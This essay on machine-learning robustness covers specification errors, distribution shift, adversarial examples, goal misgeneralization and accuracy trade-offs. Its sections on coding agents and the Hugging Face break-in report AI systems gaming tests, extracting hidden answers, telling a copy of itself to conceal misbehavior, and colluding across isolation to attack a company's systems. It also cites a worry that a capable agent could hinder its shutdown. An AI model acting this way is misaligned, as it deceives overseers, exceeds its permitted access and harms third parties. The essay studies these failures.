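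The main limitation of these experiments is that the gold standard was also a model. They measured how far one network's scores departed from another's, so they couldn't detect any gap between the gold-standard model's labels and what people want. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, but it used GPT-4's judgments to measure quality, so it has a similar limitation.

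### Does specification belong to robustness?

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) discusses flawed objectives under alignment, separately from robustness, but argues that a learned objective must itself become "more adversarially robust". If one network defines the objective and another is trained to maximize it, training pushes the second towards producing inputs that the first wrongly scores highly. The second network therefore has the same role as the attacker in the min-max formula for adversarial training.

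The best argument for this usage is that a reward model is a model like any other, so the four-part definition applies to it. The target is its agreement with people's judgments, the modifier is the policy that writes the replies, and the domain could be every policy within a distance d of the starting one. Gao and colleagues themselves interpret the fall in b with larger reward models as an improvement in robustness. Some remedies also carry over. Developers can search for bad replies that a reward model scores highly, have people label them, and add them to its training data.

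Rudner and Toner keep specification separate from robustness, as CSET does in its overview, but also say that machine learning systems should be robust to errors in their specification. In this other sense of "robust", the modifier is the written objective, and the target is how well the system does what its designers wanted. Rudner and Toner describe one method aimed at this, inverse reward design, in which the system treats its written objective as only one piece of evidence about what is good. Researchers have found that this makes systems more cautious in unfamiliar situations.

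The argument for treating specification separately is that robustness to changed conditions or attacks doesn't help if the objective is wrong. A version of the racing boat that could earn points by circling in any harbor, in any weather, with other boats trying to block it, would be more robust than the original but no closer to winning a race. A scan reader that fails at a new hospital has the right objective, a correct diagnosis, and doesn't achieve it, whereas the circling boat achieves an objective that somebody has to change. Calling both failures of robustness could lead a developer to harden a system that needs a different objective.

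Treating specification errors separately from robustness seems better as a general rule, but Hendrycks and colleagues are right about learned objectives. A reward model can give an unusual reply the wrong score, and developers can test and improve it as they would a classifier. The game's scoring had no such mistake, because the program counted points exactly as written. Hardening it would not have added the missing instruction to finish the race. It is clearest to say which component should be robust and to what, and to keep "specification error" for a difference between what the developers wanted and the objective they wrote.

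### How often coding agents cheat

Coding agents have many opportunities for reward hacking because an automatic test usually determines whether they have succeeded. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an attempt to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time, so it is partly a measure of consistency. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave the model over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

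METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same type of harness, and the estimate depended heavily on how it scored those attempts:

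| How METR scored cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | |

Every row scores the same model behavior under a different rule. Someone who wants to give the model real programming work should probably start from the first row, since a program that passes a test by copying its answer is no use outside the test. But that figure could understate the model's ability, because the model might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it hadn't cheated. It could also be too high, because any cheating that METR missed counted as success. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, and it notes that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats. It also notes that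 OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but says the review didn't change its conclusions.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures reward hacking without having to catch each instance of cheating. It gives coding agents 30 programming tasks, with solutions ranging from about 1,500 lines to about 110,000 for an operating system kernel. For each task, the agents receive a written specification and visible tests that check features one at a time. Hidden tests then check combinations of the same features. For a database, for example, the visible tests check selecting, joining and grouping data separately, and a hidden test might require all three in one query. The measure of reward hacking is the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on the hidden ones.

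The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap reached 21 percentage points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 on tasks over 25,000 lines. The 90th-percentile gap rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the solution, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Giving the agents more attempts didn't reliably close the gap, and sometimes widened it.

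Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap as reward hacking, which seems too broad. One agent's 2,900-line "compiler", which only stored the answers to the visible tests, is clearly a hack. But an agent that builds each feature properly and then fails to make them work together may just have found the task too hard. Weaker models had larger gaps, as one would expect if many of the gaps came from lack of skill. Either way, the visible tests overstate how well the program works.

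*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports that models used exploits at rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero sometimes tried to change a task's constraints to succeed, especially on harder versions of the task.

A rate of 0% is encouraging, but it covers only the exploits that the benchmark could detect. METR was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect more serious problems. But METR warns that if later models misbehave much less, they may have learned to avoid detection. The incidents that OpenAI shared with METR already included attempts by the model to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehavior.

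### Why more test data does not help

As the number of test cases grows, the average score approaches J₂(π), the expected reward under the written objective, rather than J₁(π), the expected reward under the true one. Suppose the circling boat averages 1,200 points per race with a standard deviation of 100, while a boat that finishes earns 1,000. The standard error of the circling boat's average is 10 points after 100 races and one point after 10,000, so more testing makes the tester more certain that the circling boat is better.

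Amazon's resume tool would have had the same problem. If the test data were more old resumes, labeled by whether Amazon had hired each person, a good score would have shown only that the tool could predict Amazon's past decisions. To find the fault, someone had to check something those labels didn't measure, such as whether the tool treated men and women alike.

Testing for distribution shift is easier in this respect. If a scan reader fails at a new hospital, enough correctly diagnosed scans from that hospital will reveal the failure. With a specification error, the standard used to mark the answers is wrong, so new cases marked by the same standard repeat the mistake. Gao and colleagues did find that more comparisons helped, but their labels came from the gold model, which was the true objective in their experiment. If the gold model had been wrong about what people want, extra labels would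 have taught the smaller models to copy its mistakes more exactly.

Tests help when they measure the result differently, as the hidden tests in SpecBench do. Additional visible tests of the same kind would have caught the fake compiler, which had memorised particular inputs. They wouldn't have caught a database whose features worked separately but failed together, because each one checks a single feature.

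Rudner and Toner are most concerned about errors that appear only after long use or at large scale. Their example is a recommendation system that maximizes the time people spend on a site and learns to show some of them extremist content. A longer trial that recorded only time on the site would make the system look like a success. To notice the error, its owners would have to measure something else, such as what the system recommended and to whom.

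Human judges, like automatic scores, can give a system credit for a task it has not done. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that got similar false credit by placing itself between the camera and the object. People who watched more clips from the same camera would probably have kept making the same mistake, but a second camera, set to one side, could have shown them the gap between the hand and the ball.

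## Cases that belong to more than one kind

The robotic hand that only appeared to grasp a ball is a clear specification error. Other failures are harder to place. Three questions, asked in order, settle most of them:

1. Was the written objective what the designers wanted? If not, the failure is a specification error.
2. If it was, did the inputs differ from those in training? If not, the failure is an ordinary error, which a normal test score already counts.
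3. If they did differ, did someone choose them to cause failure? If so, they are adversarial inputs. If not, the cause is distribution shift.

The racing boat that circled the harbor stops at the first question. The pneumonia detector in Indiana gets as far as the third, where the answer is no, because nobody picked those X-rays to fool it. The answers matter because each kind of failure calls for a different test and a different remedy:

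| Kind of failure | What reveals it | What repairs it |
|---|---|---|
| Specification error | Judging results by something other than the written objective | A different objective |
| Distribution shift | Correctly labelled cases from the new setting | Broader or newer training data, or handing unusual cases to people |
| Adversarial input | A search for the worst permitted input by attackers who know the defence | Training on attacked inputs, or limits on what outsiders can supply |
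| Ordinary error | More test data of the same kind | A more accurate model |

The second question concerns the distribution of inputs as a whole. Suppose someone searches a set of ordinary photographs for the few that a classifier gets wrong, then submits only those. Each photograph could have come from the training data, but such photographs are far more common among the submitted inputs than they were in training. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) therefore treats deliberate manipulation as one type of distribution shift.

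*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (2019) sorts failures by intent instead. Intentional failures are caused by an active adversary, and unintentional ones occur when a system produces a result that is formally correct but completely unsafe. The second description fits the boat, which did earn its points, but not the scan reader at hospital C, whose diagnoses were wrong. Asking about the objective first distinguishes these two cases.

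### Attacks and random noise

The third question treats attacks and accidents as different things. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue that both expose the same errors. They start from the error set, which contains every image that a model gets wrong. Robustness to noise is the chance that a randomly altered image falls outside this set. Robustness to an adversary depends on the distance from a clean image to the nearest image in the set.

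For a model that is just a weighted sum, the first quantity determines the second. Suppose that random noise with standard deviation σ on every color value causes an error with probability μ, and that μ is below one half. The nearest error is then at the ℓ2 distance

d = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the same bell-curve conversion as in randomized smoothing. If color values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.1 and μ is 0.01, then Φ⁻¹(μ) is −2.33 and d is 0.23. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 color values, so the noise typically moves it a distance of 0.1 × √3,072, or 5.54. A model that is wrong on only 1% of noisy copies therefore has an error more than 20 times closer to the original than those copies are. If an image had only three color values, the noise would typically move it 0.17, which is less than the distance to the nearest error.

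Deep networks are not weighted sums, so Ford and colleagues measured both quantities on networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For most images, the measurements were close to the formula's prediction. In one example, a network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle. The formula predicts that the nearest such error is at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189.

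They also apply a theorem that holds for any model. If a share μ of noisy copies are errors, at least half of all noisy copies lie within −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. In the example, that distance is 0.23. To double it, a developer would have to cut the error rate under noise from one in a hundred to less than two in a million.

The link is weaker for changes other than random noise. For example, adversarial training reduced accuracy under the most severe loss of contrast from about 86% to 55%. The link can also fail for noise itself. The handwritten-digit network from Mądry and colleagues resisted small attacks but did no better in noise. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a survey, reports that the benefit is provable for random noise, but that the distances attacks use often don't match the shifts that occur naturally.

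Ford and colleagues describe an accident that looks just like an attack. A network classified 57% of very noisy images correctly when the researchers added the noise themselves, but only 10% when they used the benchmark's published files, which had been compressed as JPEGs. People can hardly see the difference. In one pair of images, the network's answer changed from "space shuttle", with 99% confidence, to "submarine". Nobody had designed the compression to cause errors, so by the third question this is distribution shift.

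The third question, then, is about how the input got there. The answer affects how often the defect causes trouble, but it doesn't identify a separate defect in the model. Because attacks and random noise expose the same defect, measuring accuracy in random noise is also an easy way to check a defence. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that later attacks had defeated, and none had improved accuracy in random noise.

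### Patterns that people don't use

Adversarial inputs also make the first question harder to answer. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that attacks can exploit patterns that really do predict the right answer but that people don't use. They define a feature as any number computed from an image. If there are two categories, with y equal to +1 for one and −1 for the other, a feature f is useful if it agrees with the correct answer on average:

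E[y × f(x)] > 0

It is robustly useful if this remains true after an adversary makes the worst permitted change to every image:

E[ min over δ in S of y × f(x + δ) ] > 0

A useful but non-robust feature helps a classifier label ordinary images, but an adversary can manipulate it to make the classifier err.

To find out whether networks learn such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks wrong to people. They took a photograph of, say, a dog, picked another category such as "cat", and altered the photograph slightly until an ordinary network answered "cat". Then they labelled it "cat" and did the same for the rest of the collection. If the alterations meant nothing, a new network trained on these images should have learned nothing useful. These are the results on ordinary, correctly labelled test images, for CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet:

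| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with new labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with each category always given the same new label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row is the strongest evidence because the visible features of those training images point to the wrong answer. If every dog is labeled "cat", a network that learned from ears and fur would call real dogs cats, so the 43.7% score has to come from the alterations.

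In the reverse experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images to keep mainly what an adversarially trained network relied on. Ordinary training on those images produced a much more robust network, so the weakness comes partly from the data. But the patterns left out needn't be the only cause. Ilyas and colleagues cite another researcher's adversarial examples that don't depend on them.

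According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), researchers who were initially skeptical later replicated and extended the results. There is less agreement about what the results mean. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) proposes a stricter standard, under which a pattern counts as useful only if it helps across different ways of training.

If the developers wanted a network that recognizes dogs by the features people see, but the loss rewarded any pattern that predicts the label, the written objective seems incomplete. Ilyas and colleagues lean toward this view when they call adversarial examples a human phenomenon. People have a notion of which images are similar, which ordinary training doesn't teach the network.

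Aleksander Mądry, who worked on that study, later made the broader claim in *Robust ML*, a keynote for a 2023 workshop on automated vehicles at NIST, the American standards agency. He attributed adversarial examples, data poisoning and distribution shift to a lack of proper specification. For example, a developer asks for a model that recognizes planes without settling what that means in every case. The budget ε is one attempt to specify which changes shouldn't matter. But Mądry doubts that anyone can write a complete specification, and says that having to write one would go against what people need machine learning for. He prefers monitoring and auditing systems to certifying them.

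Mądry is probably right that a complete specification would rule out all of these failures, but this doesn't help to sort them, because a perfect objective would have prevented any failure. The first question needs a narrower reading: would the written objective count this particular case as a failure? When a network calls an altered image of a dog a cat, the loss goes up, whichever pattern caused the mistake, so the loss is right and the problem is that training didn't include such images. The circling boat gains points, so its score is wrong, and on this reading it is the only one of the two with a specification error.

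### The agent that ran past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) makes the same distinction. When the reward is wrong, a system scores well on it while behaving in an unintended way. In goal misgeneralization, the system competently pursues something other than the reward it was trained for, so it scores badly on that reward.

Their main example is CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns a reward of 10, and nothing else earns a reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still skillfully reached the right-hand end but generally ignored the coin. The reward was correct, but the levels had changed. The researchers moved the coin to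 test the agent, but they placed it at random instead of searching for the most harmful positions. Under the three questions, this therefore counts as distribution shift.

The agent kept its skills when it missed the moved coin, so practice on more levels of the original kind would have been the wrong remedy. The training levels varied a great deal, but the coin was never moved. Placing it at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which repeated the experiment, found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for an agent to collect them anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) tries another remedy, in which the agent keeps learning in the new levels without reward information.

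The unintended goal doesn't have to match the reward perfectly in training. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, an agent earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect keys it had no use for.

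Sometimes there is no fact about what the designers wanted. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time. The agent failed if the designers wanted it to reach lines but succeeded if they wanted it to reach yellow things, and the training reward was consistent with both goals. Mądry's point is strongest here, because the designers have to decide what they want before anyone can say whether the agent failed.

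### Robust skills and robust aims

In *2-D Robustness*, Mikulik (2019) proposed measuring robustness along two axes, one for how well a system's capabilities hold up and one for whether it keeps the intended objective. In a new situation, a system may break down, or it may competently achieve the wrong objective. Mikulik considers the second outcome generally more dangerous because a sufficiently capable agent might hinder attempts to shut it down.

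A system whose skills carry over to new situations is better only if its aims carry over too. If they don't, it may be better for the system to become completely confused. Robustness therefore needs separate axes for skills and aims, because on a single axis more robustness always looks like an improvement. In the four-part definition, skills and aims are separate targets, so anyone who claims that an agent is robust should say which of them stays stable.

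Mikulik concedes that there is no obvious way to measure the two axes. The drop in performance between familiar and new conditions is a single number, and one can't tell from it how much of the loss comes from each axis. A reader of *2-D Robustness* asked in the comments why misclassifying a panda is a failure of skill, when one could equally say that the system failed to keep the objective of classifying pandas accurately. A reply noted that for agents with systematic flaws, there is no very principled way to divide capabilities from preferences. If one assumes that a clumsy agent is doing exactly what it means to do, one will infer a goal that it doesn't have. Judging by its path alone, an agent that runs past the coin could be good at reaching the wall or bad at reaching the coin.

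Another comment suggests inferring a reward from the agent's behavior, then measuring the agent's skill by how many training steps a new system needs to do equally well on that reward. This has the same problem, because inferring the reward requires an assumption about how skilled the agent is.

The objection shows that behavior alone can't separate skills from aims, but developers can also intervene. According to the same discussion, a small amount of extra training or a change of prompt can help tell the two apart. If the agent reliably collects moved coins after a little training on them, it probably never lacked the skill. Langosco and colleagues also let the agent pass through the wall at the end of a CoinRun level. An agent whose goal was the wall should have stopped there or turned back. In all 114 runs in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and continued to the right.

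Langosco and colleagues also offer a formal test of whether a path is more likely to come from something pursuing one of a range of possible goals or from a policy that was not optimized for any goal. In a small grid world, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 for goal pursuit when an agent headed for the goal's old location, and 0.07 when an agent had memorized one route and got lost from a new starting point. The test works there because the possible goals are just the grid's squares. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that in larger environments, plausible goals are hard to specify in advance and the calculation quickly becomes impractical.

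### An optimizer as an adversary

Training a language model against a reward model can produce bad replies with high scores. This is a specification error in the language model, because the replies succeed under its written objective. The high scores are also mistakes by the reward model, whose objective is to match people's choices. The replies differ from the reward model's training data, so the remaining question is whether someone chose them to make the reward model fail.

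In ordinary training, nobody wants the reward model to fail, because the developers want good replies. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) describes a deliberate attack that uses reinforcement learning to train one model to exploit a reward model's mistakes. The attacking model earns reward for replies that the target scores highly but that are unlike the target's training data, which the method detects from the reward models' uncertainty. The successful attacks then become training data for a better reward model. The developers want failures in this case, so the answer to the third question is clearly yes.

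However, the reward model could receive the same bad reply in both cases, and its developers should test it in the same way. The choice of test should depend on how the inputs are selected. If a process picks inputs according to how the system responds to them, an average over random inputs will understate the failures, whether or not anyone intended them. The third question therefore works better if it asks whether a person or a process selected the inputs for their effect on the system, which would make an optimizer count as an adversary.

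A limit on how far the language model may move from its starting point restricts the optimizer much as the budget ε restricts someone who alters an image. But developers control the optimizer and can stop it early, which they can't do with an outside attacker.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports METR's finding that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another were in contact, and that about 700 took part in the attack. The attack's main purpose seems to have been to learn how the automatic scorer worked rather than to steal the answers. Many of the agents were working on tasks that had turned out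 to be impossible, so they could pass only by deceiving the scorer.

This apparent motive suggests a specification error. The score was supposed to show that an agent had solved its task as intended, but the agents pursued the score without the solution. However, the score was part of a test, and the agents' tendency to pursue it presumably came from earlier training, which the investigation did not cover. If that training rewarded only honest solutions, goal misgeneralization would be the better description. The finding about motive is also uncertain because the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) points out that the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack.

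For Hugging Face, the agents were adversaries, and the remedy is better security, as it would be for any other intruder. The scorer also faced an adversary, so OpenAI should test it against agents that study how it works. Neither measure would change what the agents pursue. To do that, OpenAI would have to find out whether their training rewarded false passes, and correct the reward if it did. If it didn't, the training needs more situations in which passing the test and solving the task require different actions.

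## How robustness differs from capability

OpenAI's agents needed skill to break into Hugging Face's systems, so whatever went wrong there, it wasn't a lack of capability. Capability is how well a system performs a task under the conditions in which people normally test it, and testers usually report it as an average. Robustness concerns what happens to that average, or to some other property, when conditions change.

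The pneumonia detectors showed that a more capable model can be less robust, since the one with the best test score did worst in Indiana. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) gives a starker example, from a range of models trained to find tumors in tissue slides. Models with 95% accuracy on slides from the training hospitals had anywhere from about 50% accuracy, no better than chance, to 95% at a new hospital. Models that were equally capable by the ordinary test therefore differed widely in robustness.

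Robustness without capability is worth little, because a system that fails ordinary tests has no good performance to keep stable. With adversarial inputs, this is a matter of arithmetic. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the error rate under attack into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

The natural error is the share of inputs that the model gets wrong without any attack. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but that a permitted change could make it get wrong. The earlier classifier, with 94% clean accuracy and 64% robust accuracy, has a natural error of 6% and a boundary error of 30%. Robust accuracy is clean accuracy minus the boundary error, so it can't exceed clean accuracy, however stable the model's answers are.

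There is no such strict limit under distribution shift, because the new setting may be easier than the old one. But the classifier that always answers "healthy" gives the same answer at every hospital without helping any patient.

### Subtracting what ordinary accuracy predicts

A model that scores well under changed conditions may do so only because it scores well everywhere. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, correct for this with a baseline. They take models that nobody trained specifically for robustness, plot each one's ordinary accuracy against its accuracy under a shift, and fit a line. Effective robustness is the distance of a model above or below that line:

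ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁(f) is the ordinary accuracy of model f, and acc₂(f) is its accuracy under the shift. β(acc₁(f)) is the value of acc₂(f) that the line predicts from acc₁(f).

They add a second measure, relative robustness, for methods that are supposed to make a model more robust:

τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

This is the accuracy under the shift after applying the method, minus the accuracy before.

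In an invented example, ordinary models with 80% accuracy typically score 65% in a new setting, and those with 90% typically score 78%. A company trains model A in the ordinary way, then retrains it for robustness to get model B.

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under shift | Predicted by the line | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 78% | 78% | 0 |
| B | 80% | 67% | 65% | +2 points |

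Model A is 11 points more accurate than B in the new setting, but it has no effective robustness, because 78% is what an ordinary model with its test score would be expected to get. Model B has two points of effective robustness, but its relative robustness is −11 points. A is the better choice for use, and its accuracy also drops less, by 12 points against 13. Effective robustness is more useful to a researcher, who wants to know whether the retraining did something that a plain gain in accuracy would not have done. Here it did, but the loss of accuracy far outweighed the benefit.

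Taori and colleagues therefore want a method to score above zero on both measures. They tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions. The classifiers included 78 ordinary ones, 86 that their developers had tried to make robust, and 30 trained on much more data than usual. Few scored above zero on both measures, and none scored high on both.

Their main interest was in natural shifts, which involve unaltered images, such as the reconstructed ImageNet test set from Recht and colleagues, photographs of objects in varied scenes, and video frames. On the reconstructed test set, the ordinary models followed the line almost perfectly, and most of the robustness methods left models on it. Doing well on artificial changes was also a poor guide. Across the models without ordinary training, effective robustness on the reconstructed test set had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness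 to corruptions such as blur and fog, and of −0.05 with effective robustness to attacks. (A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match, and 0 no relation.)

More varied training data was the only remedy that helped on several natural shifts. In the best case, it narrowed the drop on the reconstructed test set from 8.6 points to 7.5. It didn't always work, and one network trained on 300 times as much data as ImageNet contains was slightly below the line.

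Whether adversarial training helped depends on the shift and the measure. On video, Taori and colleagues scored each classifier on its worst frame in a run of nearly identical ones. Adversarially trained networks averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness on one video collection and 4.9 on another. But for networks of the ResNet-50 type, relative robustness averaged −8.5 and −0.7 points. Like model B, these networks were steadier from frame to frame but right less often on the worst frame than an ordinary network. Adversarial training made little difference on most of the other natural shifts, except on a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, where one adversarially trained network had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of 5.7.

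These classifiers date from 2020 or earlier, so the numbers don't describe current models. Another limitation is that the line depends on which ordinary models the researchers included, so adding others can change a classifier's effective robustness even though the classifier is the same.

### How often the line holds

Older theory gave little reason to expect a line at all. It only limits how far apart the two accuracies can be:

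|acc_D(f) − acc_D′(f)| ≤ d(D, D′)

where d(D, D′) is a distance between the old distribution and the new one. If that distance is 0.3, a model with 80% ordinary accuracy could score anything from 50% to 100% on the new data.

Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models to measure how widely the results scatter, and on many shifts they found very little scatter. The line accounted for 99.6% of the variation between models on the reconstructed ImageNet test set, 99.0% on small photographs with artificial fog, and 98.4% on satellite images from later years. Changing a model's size, the length of its training or the amount of training data of the same kind moved it along the line but not off it. Even methods much older than deep learning, such as labelling an image by its nearest neighbors in the training data, fell on the same line.

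These lines are straight only after both accuracies have gone through Φ⁻¹, the bell-curve conversion from randomized smoothing. Suppose a shift lowers every model's converted accuracy by 0.6. A model with 80% ordinary accuracy then scores about 60% on the shifted data, and one with 95% scores about 85%. The better model loses 10 points and the weaker one loses 20, but both are exactly on the line, so neither has any effective robustness. A shrinking drop in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that developers have found a way to make models more robust.

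The tissue slides are one exception to the line. Heavy augmentation of the training images reduced the scatter at the new hospital but did not eliminate it. Random noise added to images is another exception. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that the relation can even reverse, so that models with higher ordinary accuracy do worse under the shift. Noisy training data combined with features irrelevant to the task can be enough to cause this.

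Where the line holds, developers who raise ordinary accuracy also raise accuracy under the shift, without doing anything special for robustness. But a hospital considering a tumor detector can't tell from the detector's test score whether the line holds for its own slides, so it has to test the detector on them.

### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs. If this loss were unavoidable, developers would have to give up some capability to get robustness. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues constructed a problem in which the loss is unavoidable.

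The correct answer y is +1 or −1, with equal probability. One input, x₁, is strong evidence of y. It equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. The other d inputs are each very weak evidence. Each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centered on a small number η if y is +1 and on −η if y is −1.

Suppose p is 0.95, d is 10,000 and η is 0.03. A single weak input has the correct sign only about 51% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its expected value is three standard deviations on the correct side of zero. A classifier that uses this average is right about 99.9% of the time, compared with 95% for one that uses only x₁.

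An adversary who can change every input by up to 2η, or 0.06, can shift all the weak inputs towards the wrong answer, which moves their center from 0.03 on the correct side of zero to 0.03 on the wrong side. The averaging classifier's accuracy then falls to about 0.1%. The other classifier still has 95% accuracy, because a change of 0.06 can't turn +1 into −1.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that no cleverer classifier escapes this. If a classifier's clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, its robust accuracy is at most

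[p / (1 − p)] × δ

With p = 0.95, the fraction in brackets is 19, which gives these limits:

| Clean accuracy | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 99% | 19% |
| 98% | 38% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 95% | 95% |

The limit exists because the adversary can make a case with one answer look exactly like an ordinary case with the other. Suppose the answer is +1 and x₁ is correct. After the attack, x₁ is still +1, but the weak inputs center on −η, just as they do in an ordinary case where the answer is −1 and x₁ is wrong. Cases where x₁ is wrong make up 5% of the ordinary data, so a classifier that errs on only 1% of all the data gets at least four-fifths of them right. It therefore gets at least four-fifths of the attacked cases that look like them wrong. Under attack, then, it can be right on at most a fifth of the 95% of cases where x₁ is correct, which is 19% of all cases. A classifier that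 reaches this limit has used up all its permitted errors, so under attack it fails on every case where x₁ is wrong.

More training data would not help, because the conflict is in the distribution itself. But Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that standard image collections do not have this structure. In CIFAR-10, the two closest training images from different categories still differ by about 54 of the 255 steps in at least one color value. The adversary can usually change each value by only 8 steps, so the two images would not become identical even if it altered both towards each other. Yang and colleagues found the same kind of separation in three other collections, apart from a handful of duplicated or very noisy images.

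They then prove that a perfect classifier is possible when the categories are separated. Suppose images from different categories are always at least 2r apart, and a classifier assigns every image to the category that contains the closest image. An adversary who moves an image by less than r leaves it within r of its own category and more than r from every other, so the classifier still labels it correctly. In the problem from Tsipras and colleagues, the categories overlap, because x₁ is sometimes wrong and the tails of a bell curve never reach zero.

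This proves that such a classifier exists, but not that anyone can train it. The classifier in the proof requires access to every possible image in each category. The robust networks that Yang and colleagues trained still lost accuracy. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training gave 93.8% clean accuracy and no robust accuracy, while their most robust network had 84.7% clean accuracy and 52.3% robust accuracy. Yang and colleagues attribute the loss to the training methods, which produced networks that did much better on the training images than on new ones. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, narrowed this gap.

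Later results on CIFAR-10 support Yang and colleagues. The most robust model on RobustBench is only about one percentage point below the ordinary network listed there in clean accuracy, although it needed far more training images.

The two theorems are compatible because one covers data whose categories can overlap after an adversary alters the inputs, and the other covers data whose categories stay separate. Clear photographs of cats and trucks seem to stay separate. Scans of early disease may not, because they can look much like scans of healthy tissue, so the trade-off could be real for them.

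### The Go program that loses to a weak player

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, point out that the board game Go has no fundamental trade-off between ordinary and robust performance, because one player's gain is the other's loss and perfect play can't be exploited. Go programs also train against an opponent from the start. If high capability brought robustness in any domain, we would expect it to do so in Go.

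KataGo is a free Go program that learned by playing against copies of itself. Before each move, it searches through possible continuations, and the amount of search is counted in visits. With 4,096 visits per move, it is already much stronger than the best professionals.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. This adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo. It could query KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the network's weights, and in the games it could make only legal moves.

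Their first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. The researchers blocked the trick with a rule about when KataGo could pass, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 games.

So they trained another adversary against the protected version, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's training took. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. Against the original KataGo, without the passing rule, the adversary won 97.3% of games at 4,096 visits per move. It won 82% at a million visits and 72% at ten million,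 though each figure comes from only 50 games. Ten million visits can take over an hour per move even on a powerful home computer.

The adversary plays Go so poorly that amateurs beat it, yet it beats KataGo, which beats the world's best professionals. A Go expert on the team learned the ring strategy by studying the adversary's games and, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. The expert even won after giving KataGo nine free stones, a head start with which a human professional would almost never lose.

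Whether KataGo is superhuman despite losing to such a strategy depends on what "superhuman" describes. KataGo plays far better than any human against the opponents people normally use to measure strength in Go, and its losses to the adversary don't change that. But its win rate didn't stay stable when the opponent's strategy changed.

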